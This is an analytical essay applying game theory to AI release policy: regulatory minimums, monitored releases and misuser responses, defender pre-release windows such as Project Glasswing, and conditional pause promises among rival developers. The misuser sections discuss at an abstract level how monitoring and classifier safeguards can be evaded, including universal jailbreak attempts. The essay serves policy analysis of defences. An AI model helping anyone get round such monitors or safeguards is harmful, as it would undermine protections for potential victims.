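Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show that a low legal standard can be worse than none if it applies to the wrong company. In their model, one company develops a general-purpose AI and another adapts it for a particular use, such as health care. Each decides how much to invest in performance and in safety, and they share the revenue from the finished product. A regulator can set a minimum safety level for either company or both, with penalties strict enough that neither breaks the rule.

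In the simplest example, the two companies split the revenue equally. Each unit of safety brings in 1 unit of revenue, and a company that adds an amount *s* of safety pays *s*². Performance works the same way, so it is left out here. Because each company receives only half of the revenue from the safety it adds, it maximizes its profit by adding 0.25, and the finished product has a safety level of 0.5.

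Now suppose a law requires the specialist's finished product to have a safety level of at least 0.4. The product's safety level is already 0.5, but the law lowers it to 0.4. The general-purpose developer stops investing in safety because the specialist must now reach 0.4 even without its help. This raises the general-purpose developer's payoff from safety from 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.25² = 0.1875 to 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The specialist then does only what the law requires. In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety. A minimum of 0.6 raises safety to 0.6, although the specialist still makes the entire safety investment.

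Laufer and colleagues prove that with quadratic costs like these, some safety minimum for the specialist alone will backfire whenever both companies would have invested in both safety and performance without regulation. In their simulations, letting the companies bargain over how to share the revenue didn't prevent this. A minimum doesn't backfire if it applies only to the general-purpose developer, or if it is higher than the level of safety the market would have reached anyway. A legislature that turned current practice into law would set the minimum at about that level, so it should be careful about applying it only to the companies that adapt models.

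Well-chosen rules for both companies can make everyone better off. If the general-purpose developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist must bring the product up to 1, safety doubles, and each company's payoff from safety rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. They couldn't achieve this by exchanging promises, because once the general-purpose developer had invested 0.5, the specialist would get 0.3125 by adding its usual 0.25 but only 0.25 by adding the promised 0.5. The general-purpose developer would foresee this and invest less from the start. The law works as a commitment device for both companies, and Laufer and colleagues point out that both would be willing to pay for it.

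The model has only one company at each stage and treats safety as a single number. If there were several general-purpose developers, a specialist might be able to switch to one that had done more of the safety work, which could give developers less reason to cut that work. Laufer and colleagues leave the effects of competition open.

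## How misusers respond to an announced release

Regulators and evaluators can ask a developer for evidence, but misusers have to rely on what the developer publishes and on what they learn by trying the model. When a developer announces a capable new model with safeguards, a misuser might give up, wait for the model, switch to a different one, or look for a way around the safeguards. A policy that discourages one of these responses can encourage another.

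### Deterrence and displacement

Suppose a developer monitors how people use its model. Misusing the model is worth 10 to a misuser, but if the developer detects the misuse, the misuser also loses 20, for example through prosecution. The misuser could instead use a weaker, unmonitored model, which is worth 3. These numbers are invented.

If the misuser believes the developer detects a share *d* of misuse, the monitored model is worth 10 − 20*d* to them, which is less than 3 when *d* is above 35%.

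| Believed detection rate | Value of the monitored model | Misuser without a substitute | Misuser with a substitute worth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6 | Uses the monitored model | Uses the monitored model |
| 40% | 2 | Uses the monitored model | Switches |
| 60% | −2 | Gives up | Switches |

Monitoring deters a misuser who has no substitute model once they believe the detection rate is above 50%. If the misuser has a substitute, even perfect monitoring can only displace the misuse to that model. If harm is proportional to what the misuser gains, displacement reduces it by 70%, but the remaining harm occurs through a model that nobody monitors.

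Displacing misusers to other models reduces harm less as those models improve. If the unmonitored model were worth 8 to the misuser, they would switch once they believed the detection rate was 10%, and the harm would fall by only a fifth. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026), Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models as good at hacking as its own best within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies might release them without safeguards against misuse.

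A misuser may also wait for the monitored model to be released. Suppose the misuser has the resources for only one attempt and believes the detection rate will be 20%, and each month of waiting reduces the misuser's payoff by 0.5. The monitored model will be worth 6 to the misuser on release, so the misuser waits if the release is less than six months away and otherwise uses the substitute now. Announcing an early date can therefore postpone misuse and give potential victims time to prepare, but the misuser also learns when to be ready.

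Better monitoring gives misusers more reason to look for ways around it, so a developer that improves its monitoring also has to make it harder to evade. Suppose a search for a way around the monitoring has a 20% chance of success, and success removes any risk of detection. If the misuser believes the detection rate is 20%, success raises their payoff from 6 to 10, so the search is worth up to 0.8. If they believe the rate is 35% or more, they would otherwise settle for the substitute, so success raises their payoff from 3 to 10 and the search is worth up to 1.4.

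Developers can't easily tell which response their announcement has caused. They can see in their logs the probing and misuse they caught, but a misuser who has given up looks the same as one who is waiting or has gone elsewhere.

### Why misusers might not believe a detection rate

Every developer wants misusers to believe that its detection rate is above 35%, whatever the true rate is, so misusers learn nothing from an untested claim. Suppose three-quarters of developers detect 20% of misuse, the rest detect 60%, and all of them claim 60%. A misuser who knows this expects a rate of 30% and uses the model. If the developer is one that detects 60%, the misuser's expected payoff is −2, and both the developer and the misuser would have been better off if the misuser had known the true rate.

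Outsiders can supply the missing proof by testing the monitoring and publishing the results. The misuser would switch if they confirmed a rate of 60%. But if they published a rate of 20%, the misuser would learn that the model is worth 6, and the result would attract people who had overestimated the monitoring. A developer with weak monitoring therefore has a good reason to fix it before publishing results, although misusers may become suspicious if other developers publish theirs and that developer doesn't.

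The details of a test can help misusers even when the overall result is good. Suppose only one of ten broad approaches gets past the monitoring. A misuser who can try only two has a 20% chance of success. If a report lists eight approaches that the developer catches, the misuser tries the other two and is certain to succeed. Testers can avoid this by publishing how hard they tried and how often they succeeded, and giving the methods only to the developer, though the public then has to trust the testers' account.

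When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it used separate AI systems called classifiers to detect requests about hacking and some other dangerous subjects and pass them to a weaker model. Anthropic said it expected misusers to be motivated to get around these safeguards. It reported that outsiders seeking a reward had spent over 1,000 hours without finding a "universal jailbreak", a method that works across many kinds of request, but that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. Reporting the institute's progress makes Anthropic's other claims more believable, but it also tells misusers that a universal jailbreak may be possible to find. Anthropic doubted that anyone could prevent all such methods, and aimed to make them slow and costly enough that it could detect them before anyone used them widely.

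### Giving defenders the model first

Monitoring affects which model a misuser chooses, but repairing a target reduces the value of attacking it with any model, including one that nobody monitors. During a pre-release window, selected defenders have access to a model before the public does, which is meant to give them time to make such repairs.

The idea comes from security researchers, who usually tell a software maker about a flaw in private and publish the details later. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) traces the theory to a 2008 model by Arora, Telang and Xu, in which a coordinator decides how long to keep a flaw secret and the maker decides when to release a patch. The best deadline is long enough for the maker to write the patch but short enough to make it hurry. The industry settled on a 90-day deadline.

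Keeping a flaw secret protects users only if attackers don't find it themselves and can't quickly work out an attack by studying the patch. AI makes it easier to find flaws and to work out attacks from patches. Landolt and colleagues build on a 2019 model by Canann, in which publishing flaws helps only if enough users install the patches and attackers can find the flaws so easily that they would attack anyway. If AI makes finding flaws easy for everyone, keeping a particular flaw secret no longer gives defenders much of a lead, though having a better model than the attackers might.

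In most security games, such as those used to plan airport patrols, the defender commits first. Landolt and colleagues instead make the AI developer the leader, which commits to a window of *W* week-long rounds. The defender gets the new model immediately, while the attacker must use the previous generation until the window closes. If *W* is zero, both get the new model immediately. The developer can also impose an embargo, which withholds the new model from both.

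The defender and the attacker then race to patch or exploit up to three flaws. The defender has to find each flaw, then write, test and ship a patch. The attacker only has to find the flaw and build a working attack, or it can wait for the patch and work backwards from that. Each side attempts one step a week, and its chance of success depends on which model it has, except that shipping a tested patch always succeeds. After the patch ships, another 11% of users install it each week.

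An attacker with a working attack can use it every week, causing damage equal to the share of users who have not installed the patch. Four weeks after the patch ships, for example, 44% of users have it and an attack causes damage of 0.56. The game is zero-sum because the attacker's gain is always the defender's loss. It is also *stochastic*, meaning that chance and the players' actions together determine which situation they face next.

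Backward induction solves this contest, working back from week 48, after which nothing counts. If *V*(θ) is the value of situation θ to the defender, and *x* and *y* are the two sides' mixed strategies for that week, then

*V*(θ) = max over *x* of [ min over *y* of E( *R* + *V*(θ′) ) ],

where *R* is minus the damage done that week, θ′ is the situation that follows (whose value the calculation has already found), and E is the average over chance. Both sides know everything that has happened so far, and this calculation gives each situation exactly one value.

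The developer's payoff from a window of *W* weeks is

*U*(*W*) = *u*(*W*) − *c* · ℓ(*W*).

Here *u*(*W*) is the defender's welfare, the value of the whole contest minus a small penalty for each action the defender takes. The developer loses *c* for each of the ℓ(*W*) weeks it keeps the model from the attacker. With 48 weeks there are only 50 policies, counting immediate release and the embargo, so Landolt and colleagues solve the contest for each and pick the one with the highest *U*.

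An embargo is unlikely to be the best option in this comparison, because the developer loses as much as it would with a 48-week window, but the defender is left with the older model.

### What the panel estimated and what the model found

Nobody has measured how often a given AI model helps someone write a patch in a week. Landolt and colleagues instead asked GPT-5.1, an OpenAI language model, to play five security experts, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer. Each simulated expert read the same test results and safety documents and estimated weekly success rates for five models, from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the public because of its hacking ability. The panel estimated the chance of building a working attack in a week at 4% with GPT-4o, 14% with Claude Opus 4.6 and 26% with Mythos Preview.

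For a single flaw, the average time to finish a series of steps is the sum of one divided by each step's success rate. The panel's average estimates imply these times when both sides have the same model:

| Model | Weeks for the attacker to build an attack | Weeks for the defender to ship a patch |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39 | 35 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 23 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 13 |
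| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 | 10 |

The defender is slightly faster than the attacker when both have either of the two oldest models, and about three weeks slower when both have Mythos Preview. After the patch ships, users need about nine more weeks to install it. If the defender has Mythos Preview while the attacker still has Opus 4.6, the defender ships the patch in about 10 weeks and the attacker needs about 12.

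In the full game, when both sides move from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the attack frequency rises from 0.27 to 0.34. The defender's welfare hardly changes, going from −13.79 to −13.22. Landolt and colleagues call this a Red Queen's race, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run to stay in the same place. If the defender has Mythos Preview and the attacker has only Opus 4.6, the defender's welfare rises to −9.47 and the attack frequency falls to 0.26.

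The paper tested whether the result depended on the panel's exact numbers by drawing 150 random sets of success rates for each new model, based on how much the five "experts" disagreed. These runs had one flaw.

| New model, and the one before it | Draws in which a pre-release is best | Median window |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, after GPT-4o | 87% | 25 weeks |
| Opus 4.5, after o4-mini | 85% | 19 weeks |
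| Opus 4.6, after Opus 4.5 | 80% | 11 weeks |
| Mythos Preview, after Opus 4.6 | 95% | 12 weeks |

The main result for Mythos Preview is a 24-week window, which comes from a version with two flaws. Compared with immediate release, the window raises the defender's welfare by 3.48 and lowers the attack frequency from 0.34 to 0.27. Delay lowers the developer's payoff by 0.05 a week, or 1.2 over the whole window, which leaves the developer with a net gain of 2.28.

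The case for some window is much stronger than the case for 24 weeks. The best window rose from 12 weeks to 24 when a second flaw was added, and real defenders face thousands of flaws, though they also have more than one person working on them. Landolt and colleagues also couldn't find public data on what delay costs a developer. They chose 0.05 from the range of costs at which the developer neither releases at once nor waits until the end, for an invented pair of models. They report that a pre-release remained best for Mythos Preview at every cost they examined, though its length changed, and they describe the result as a strategy, not a precise duration.

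The random draws also understate the uncertainty, because one language model played all five roles using the same evidence. Its answers are likely to share mistakes that the spread between them doesn't measure.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave defenders early access to Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. These organisations could use the model to find and repair flaws, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use. It promised a public report within 90 days but set no date for a general release, saying only that it wanted to release models of this class widely once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs.

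Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. The 24-week window would have lasted until 22 September. The release ended the window for most uses of the model, but the window has not officially closed for hacking. In Landolt and colleagues' model, the attacker gets the hacking abilities when the window closes. The public did not get them with Fable 5, because its classifiers pass cybersecurity requests to an older model. Anthropic at first gave Mythos 5, the version without those safeguards, only to Glasswing partners. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the later Fable 5.2 still sends many such requests to weaker models.

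Anthropic therefore relied mainly on deciding who could use which abilities, and less on deciding when. In October it merged Glasswing into a programme with three levels of access. According to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, security teams can apply for defensive work such as analysing malware, organisations can also apply to test systems through authorised attacks, and a small group vetted together with the US government can test systems such as power grids. Landolt and colleagues leave safeguards and differences between defenders to future work. In their analysis, the public model has no safeguards for the attacker to probe, and the attacker never gives up because attacking has no downside for it.

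Glasswing's defenders found flaws much faster than they repaired them. By 22 May, partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software, according to Anthropic's first update. Anthropic had also reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who are often volunteers. The maintainers had patched 75 of these. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches.

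That update came early in the usual 90 days, but the gap persisted. On 2 November, Anthropic's public dashboard listed 5,087 reported flaws of all severities in open-source software, of which maintainers had patched 629, or about 12%. Some of the reports were also wrong. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, had analysed 34 of the 45 reports he received and found that 19 weren't security flaws (Infosecurity Magazine, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, 2026).

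Companies that repair their own code can do much better. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, found and fixed 271 flaws in one version while testing Mythos Preview. But Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) reports that Anthropic and 33 partner organisations found more than 135,000 flaws in total, with just over 9,300 patches. Not every flaw needs an urgent patch, and these figures probably miss some repairs.

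The game-theoretic model gives some support to the view that patching matters most. When Landolt and colleagues varied the success rates, the defender's ability to write and test patches had the largest effect on its welfare. But they assume that a better AI model speeds up both writing and testing. If patching speed depends on overworked volunteers, a longer window would give them more time, but a better AI model might mainly add to their backlog.

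### Leaks, hidden attackers and the developer's motives

Defenders lose their advantage over attackers if the new model leaks. On the day Anthropic announced Glasswing, a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to Mythos Preview, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). They reportedly kept using it regularly, though not for cybersecurity. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems.

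A window might be worthwhile even if the risk of a leak is large. In the 24-week case, the developer gives up 1.2 to gain 3.48, so the window is better than immediate release unless attackers have more than about a 66% chance of getting the model on the first day. But this calculation treats all defenders as one. In reality, a leak could give attackers a model that most defenders still can't use, which is worse than releasing it to everybody.

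Giving more defenders access makes leaks more likely. If each organisation had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking the model each week, 50 organisations would get through 24 weeks without a leak about 30% of the time, but 200 would do so less than 1% of the time. Glasswing grew from roughly 50 to 200 organisations in June. Anthropic required the new organisations to meet its security standards first, which would reduce the risk from each.

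Landolt and colleagues also assume that the defender can see exactly how far the attacker has got. A real defender can't, so it may patch the wrong flaw first or ship a patch when doing so helps an attacker who is studying it. They acknowledge that this assumption makes their defender too strong, but argue that a pre-release would still be chosen because the protection comes from having a better model. That is plausible, but they don't solve a version in which the attacker's progress is hidden, and the best length for the pre-release could well be different there.

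Glasswing offers a rough check on the panel's numbers. The panel's rates imply that a defender with Mythos Preview needs about seven weeks to write, test and ship a patch for a flaw it has already found. In May, Anthropic reported an average of two weeks for serious flaws that Mythos Preview had found. That average presumably covers only patched flaws, which would make it too low, because maintainers had not yet patched most of the flaws reported to them.

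In the payoff equation, the developer weighs the defender's losses as heavily as the defender does. A developer that counted less than about 34% of those losses would prefer immediate release to the 24-week window, although it might still choose a shorter window. Landolt and colleagues recognise that a developer's own costs could lead it to choose a window that is too short for society. Reputation, liability and concern for others give a developer some reason to protect other people's software, but nobody knows how much they would influence a developer facing months of lost sales.

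A developer may not control when its models are available. After the June release, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic later restored it.

### Part-way through the window

A developer that announces a window may want to change it before it ends. In the model of Landolt and colleagues, this temptation is probably small on average, because each week of delay lowers the developer's payoff by the same amount and neither side gains by working more slowly. The developer would mainly want to change the window in response to luck. For example, if all users had installed every patch by week 20, the last four weeks of delay would protect no one, and the developer could raise its payoff by 0.2 by releasing immediately.

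A deadline meant to make people hurry creates a stronger temptation to postpone the release, as in the model by Arora and colleagues. Suppose a software maker can finish its patches in 12 weeks at a cost of 3, or in 24 weeks at a cost of 1. If the AI developer releases its model before the patches are ready, the software maker loses 10 and the developer loses 4. The developer also loses 2 for every 12 weeks it delays.

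The developer announces a 12-week window. If the developer can't change the date, the software maker hurries, and the developer loses only 2. If the developer can change it, the software maker takes its time. At week 12, the developer would lose 4 more by releasing the model but only 2 more by waiting another 12 weeks, so it extends the window and loses 4 in total. The short deadline is therefore time-inconsistent.

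The developer can also be tempted to release early. Suppose it announces a 24-week delay and the software maker plans accordingly. Then a rival launches, and waiting the second 12 weeks would lose the developer 5 instead of 2. The developer now prefers to release at week 12 and lose 4, and the software maker loses 10 because it believed the announcement. A software maker that foresees this will hurry whatever the developer promises, and lose 3 instead of 1.

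Setting the release for when a certain share of users have installed the patches, instead of for a fixed date, would adjust the window to the pace of patching. But somebody would have to measure that share, and software makers would again have less reason to hurry.

Anthropic made the wide release of Mythos-class models depend on the strength of its safeguards, which outsiders could not easily observe. On 2 June, it wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built the necessary safeguards. On 9 June, it released Fable 5, saying its safeguards were now strong enough. A software maker that relied on the earlier statement to plan its repairs would have had only seven days before the release, though Anthropic may have finished the safeguards that week, and its limits on hacking requests kept most people from using the most dangerous abilities.

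## Rival developers and promises that depend on them

A rival's launch can tempt a developer to end a pre-release window early or to break a promise to withhold a dangerous model. In the release game, a careless developer gains 4 by releasing after a finding of danger, so a penalty of 4 stops it. Now suppose a rival is about to launch and customers who go to the rival won't come back. If withholding would lose the developer another 5 in later sales, releasing gains it 9, and a penalty of 4 is no longer enough. Without a penalty, even the careful developer would now release the model, because releasing leaves it with 10 − 12 = −2 and withholding would leave it with −5.

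Withholding a model also prevents less harm once a rival has released a comparable one. Suppose misusers who can't get the developer's model would use the rival's instead and do 80% as much damage. Withholding a dangerous model then averts harm of 10 instead of 50. The evaluator's test, which finds danger 16% of the time, averts only 1.6 on average and costs 2. The evaluator therefore doesn't run it, even if the developer is certain to keep its promise.

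This argument is weaker when the danger comes from the model itself, because a second model adds its own risk. If two models each have an independent 20% chance of causing a catastrophe that can happen only once, releasing the second raises the total chance from 20% to 36%.

### Two developers with dangerous models

Suppose two developers each have a dangerous model ready. Both would suffer from a disaster that discredited the whole industry, but each would like to have the market to itself. The payoffs are invented, and the developer's is listed first.

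| | Rival withholds | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Developer withholds | 8, 8 | 2, 10 |
| Developer releases | 10, 2 | 5, 5 |

Releasing is better for the developer whatever the rival does. If the rival withholds, the developer gets 10 by releasing and 8 by withholding. If the rival releases, the developer gets 5 by releasing and 2 by withholding. The same is true for the rival, so both release and get 5 each, although each would get 8 if both withheld, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

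If the two developers promise each other to withhold and nothing enforces the promises, both break them. A developer that believes its rival's promise can get 10 by breaking its own, and one that doesn't believe it breaks its own to avoid getting 2. Even with enforcement, neither developer makes an unconditional promise. A developer that binds itself to withhold gets 2 if its rival remains free, and if it expects the rival to bind itself, it would rather remain free and get 10.

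A promise can instead depend on the rival, but the condition has to refer to the rival's promise. If two developers each promise only "I will withhold if you do", they keep their word if both withhold and also if both release. Suppose instead that each developer can sign a binding contract that obliges it to withhold if both have signed and leaves it free otherwise. If both sign, each gets 8. If only one signs, both release and each gets 5. A developer therefore gains 3 by signing if its rival signs, and loses nothing by signing if its rival refuses.

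In 2010, Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet proved more generally that conditional commitments in a two-player game can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could secure against a hostile opponent. In this game, that minimum is 5. The outcome can be lopsided. For example, if a public draw let one developer release alone a quarter of the time, and both withheld otherwise, that developer would get 8.5 on average and its rival 6.5. The theorem shows that cooperation is possible, but it does not establish whether the developers would reach a deal, or which one.

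A conditional promise can also be enforced with a smaller penalty than an unconditional one. A penalty of 2 is enough, because the promise has to hold only when the rival withholds. An unconditional promise must also hold after the rival has released, which takes a penalty of 3.

A fast response can replace the penalty. Suppose the payoffs build up evenly over a year, and one developer breaks the agreement at the start. If its rival notices and releases too after three months, the first developer gets an annual rate of 10 for a quarter of the year and 5 for the rest. That totals 6.25, less than the 8 it would have got by withholding. The rival's threat is credible because releasing is its best response to a release. However, if both know when the competition will end, each gains by cheating near the end, when the other has too little time to respond. Each then wants to cheat before the other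 does, and the agreement breaks down.

### What each developer has to verify

Each developer must be able to read the other's promise and see what enforces it. It must also know whether the rival has a model that the promise covers, since a rival with nothing ready to release isn't giving anything up. Finally, it must know whether the rival is keeping the promise. Everyone can see a public release, but not a private release to a few customers or a safeguard the rival has quietly weakened.

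A developer may release a model just because it is unsure whether its rival is withholding. Suppose a developer pays a penalty of 4 if it releases while its rival is withholding, and believes the rival is withholding with probability *p*. Withholding is worth 8*p* + 2(1 − *p*), and releasing is worth 6*p* + 5(1 − *p*), so the developer withholds only if *p* is above 60%. A penalty of 10 lowers that threshold to about 27%, so stronger enforcement can partly make up for weaker verification.

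Private assurances don't raise *p* by much. With the penalty of 4, a developer that plans to release still gets 6 if its rival withholds and 5 if its rival releases, so it would claim to be withholding whether or not it was. Aumann saw the same problem in Artemis's announcement that she would hunt stag.

More rivals make verification harder. If a developer's promise holds only while all four of its rivals keep theirs, and each rival independently has a 90% chance of doing so, the condition is met about 66% of the time.

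### Anthropic's pause clause

In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its "scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the safety procedures for a given level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* calls this promise perhaps the policy's most notable aspect, and says the company was adopting the whole policy "unilaterally".

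The promise always had an exception for rivals. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traces how the exception, set out in a footnote, changed between versions. In version 1.0, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The exception in version 2.0, from October 2024, was much broader. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of its thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. It would also put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

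In May 2025, Anthropic still summarised the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the later rewrite, acknowledges in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily think the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", although it had always been able to revise the policy.

Version 3.0 replaced the pause clause on 24 February 2026. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. An appendix covers promises that depend on competitors. In version 3.4, from July 2026, Anthropic words them roughly as follows:

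| What Anthropic knows about its competitors | What it promises |
|---|---|
| "Clear evidence" that none will soon have a highly capable model, when Anthropic has one or is about to | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
| "Strong evidence" that all those with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that they have contained the risk | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and to delay as needed |
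| "Strong evidence" that one has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make "a significant effort" to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The first promise applies when no rival is close enough to take the market, which is when Anthropic loses least by withholding a model. The second resembles the conditional promise in the two-developer game, but it depends on what competitors do rather than what they have promised, so two developers with this clause could both release without breaking it. Anthropic makes no promise to delay if even one competitor has an equally capable model and weak safeguards, or if Anthropic can't tell whether one does. According to the appendix, Anthropic will often lack the information to know which case applies.

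In April 2026 Anthropic revised these promises to add that it might pause even where the appendix didn't require it to, and version 3.4 says that it "would strongly consider" doing so. The July revision also narrowed the definition of a highly capable model. AI now has to make overall progress dramatically faster, not just maintain a pace that would otherwise have fallen. In its November securities filing, Anthropic said it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. What Anthropic has to do may therefore soon depend on whether it has a significant lead and how safe its competitors are.

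### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic mainly argues that if it paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It would also lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. The company acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

Anthropic (2026) also gave more practical reasons when it announced version 3.0. Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, because its models passed most of the quick biology tests without clearly being dangerous. Governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped. Some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. One example is security against the most capable state hackers, which the research organisation RAND considers "currently not possible".

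Williams and Freund explain that the old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that it had passed a threshold, since passing one could force it to pause.

Williams and Freund nevertheless think that Anthropic is more likely to release models with unacceptable risks without the pause clause. Breaking the old promise would have attracted scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators, while keeping it would have shown that the company took the danger seriously, because a pause is expensive. They think that releasing a model after reporting that the risk is too high would attract less scrutiny, and that the report would be weaker evidence that the company takes the danger seriously. They also worry that other developers will copy the weaker promise without Anthropic's new reports on risk. If the problem really is collective, they argue, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation.

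Their overall view is more favourable than these criticisms suggest. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep.

Their analysis also shows that the new policy reversed the default. Previously, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors didn't have similar ones. Now it starts from weaker safeguards and promises stronger ones if competitors have them or if it has a clear lead. The two rules give similar results when everyone knows what competitors are doing. When nobody knows, the old rule favours withholding a model, while the new one allows its release. Good evidence about competitors is rare, so the change of default probably matters more than the promise being conditional.

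### OpenAI's adjustment clause

In April 2025 OpenAI added a similar provision to its Preparedness Framework. If another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards", OpenAI "may adjust our requirements". It would first confirm that the risk landscape had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards at a more protective level, presumably than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

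Like Anthropic's policy before 2026, this clause keeps strong safeguards as the default. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival also limits how far two developers with the same clause could lower their safeguards in response to each other. If OpenAI lowered its safeguards but kept them stronger than a rival's, the rival couldn't cite OpenAI as a reason to lower its own. A third developer without such a clause could still set a very low standard for both.

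Outsiders can easily check only whether OpenAI has announced an adjustment, because OpenAI judges the other conditions itself. The condition about overall risk may be easy to meet after a rival's release, if misusers would switch to the rival's model. OpenAI may also drop the clause when it rewrites the framework.

### How competition brings releases forward

Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, models two firms that each choose when to release an AI system. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and Qi calls it "preliminary and incomplete". In the model, a system's quality rises with development time, though more and more slowly, and higher-quality systems cause less harm. The first firm to release gets a larger share of the market. Each firm values early income more than late income and ignores the harm to the public.

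In Qi's numerical example, quality at time *t* is 1 − e^(−*t*), future income loses value at a rate of 0.1, and the first firm gets 70% of the market. A firm without a rival would release at time 2.40, when quality has reached 0.91. With a rival, the first release comes at the time *t* when leading is just as good as following:

0.7 × e^(−0.1*t*) × (1 − e^(−*t*)) = 0.3 × e^(−0.24) × 0.91.

The solution is 0.38, when quality is only 0.32. The best time for society, which also counts the harm, is 2.64.

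Qi concludes that both firms release at 0.38, but the paper's payoffs contradict this. If both did, each would get half the market and a payoff of about 0.15, but either could get 0.21 by waiting until 2.40 and accepting the smaller share. The payoffs support one release at 0.38 and another at 2.40. The first release is still far too early, but the evidence for a general rush is weaker than Qi suggests.

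Unenforced promises have no effect in this model, but if both firms bind themselves to wait until 2.40, the result is close to the social optimum. Qi presents Anthropic's decision to drop its pause clause as confirmation of the theory, and quotes the company's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, as saying that unilateral restraint "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals carried on.

In Qi's model, though, unilateral restraint would help a great deal. If one firm bound itself to wait until 2.40, the other would not fear coming second and would use the time to improve its product, releasing just before 2.40. The firm that bound itself would still get 0.21, the same as in the race. The benefit depends on the rival wanting more time, and it assumes that a more developed model is safer. Release policies mostly deal with the opposite case, in which a more capable model is more dangerous.

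### A pledge to slow down

One developer's restraint achieves much less in the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), an unreviewed preprint. Each of three AI companies chooses a fixed share of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. The model covers the period from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A company that reaches that last stage earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe caused by any one company destroys what all three stand to gain.

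A company accepts another month of delay only if this reduces the danger by enough. In Gan's measure of cumulative danger, the minimum reduction for a racing company is

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π = 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 ≈ 8.3%.

Here *N* is the number of companies and *r* is the monthly rate at which future gains lose value. The sensitivity κ measures how much a month's lead improves a company's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the companies stand to gain. The term *Nr* appears because each company counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. A common rule for all three would require a reduction of only *r*, or 0.25%, because it would reflect the whole danger and give no company a lead.

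| | Share of computing power spent on capability | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 75% |
| One slows down, the others respond | 0.06% for one, 35% for the others | 57% |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% | 6% |

One company's pledge therefore reduces risk by about 27% of the amount that the same limit would if it bound everyone. A voluntary pledge by all three wouldn't hold, because each would gain by speeding up again. Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026. The accord covers safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, so in the model it doesn't slow the race.

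These percentages illustrate a scenario and don't estimate real risks. Gan takes the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets κ so that racing companies choose to use half their computing power for capability. The companies also choose their shares only once, so none can promise to slow down only while its rivals do. The result is evidence against unconditional pledges by one company, as in the two-developer game, but it doesn't test conditional ones.

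### Warnings that rivals don't believe

Developers might agree to slow down if they agreed that the danger was real. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper on the website of the machine-learning conference ICML, considers two competing AI labs that each receive private warnings of danger. Each decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. Fear of losing their place in the race can lead the labs to require too high a level of risk before they act, and even compelling warnings then fail to produce joint action.

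A lab that discloses only its most alarming evidence can make its rival distrust everything it shares. In the model, a warning is most credible when the rival is nearly able to verify the evidence itself.

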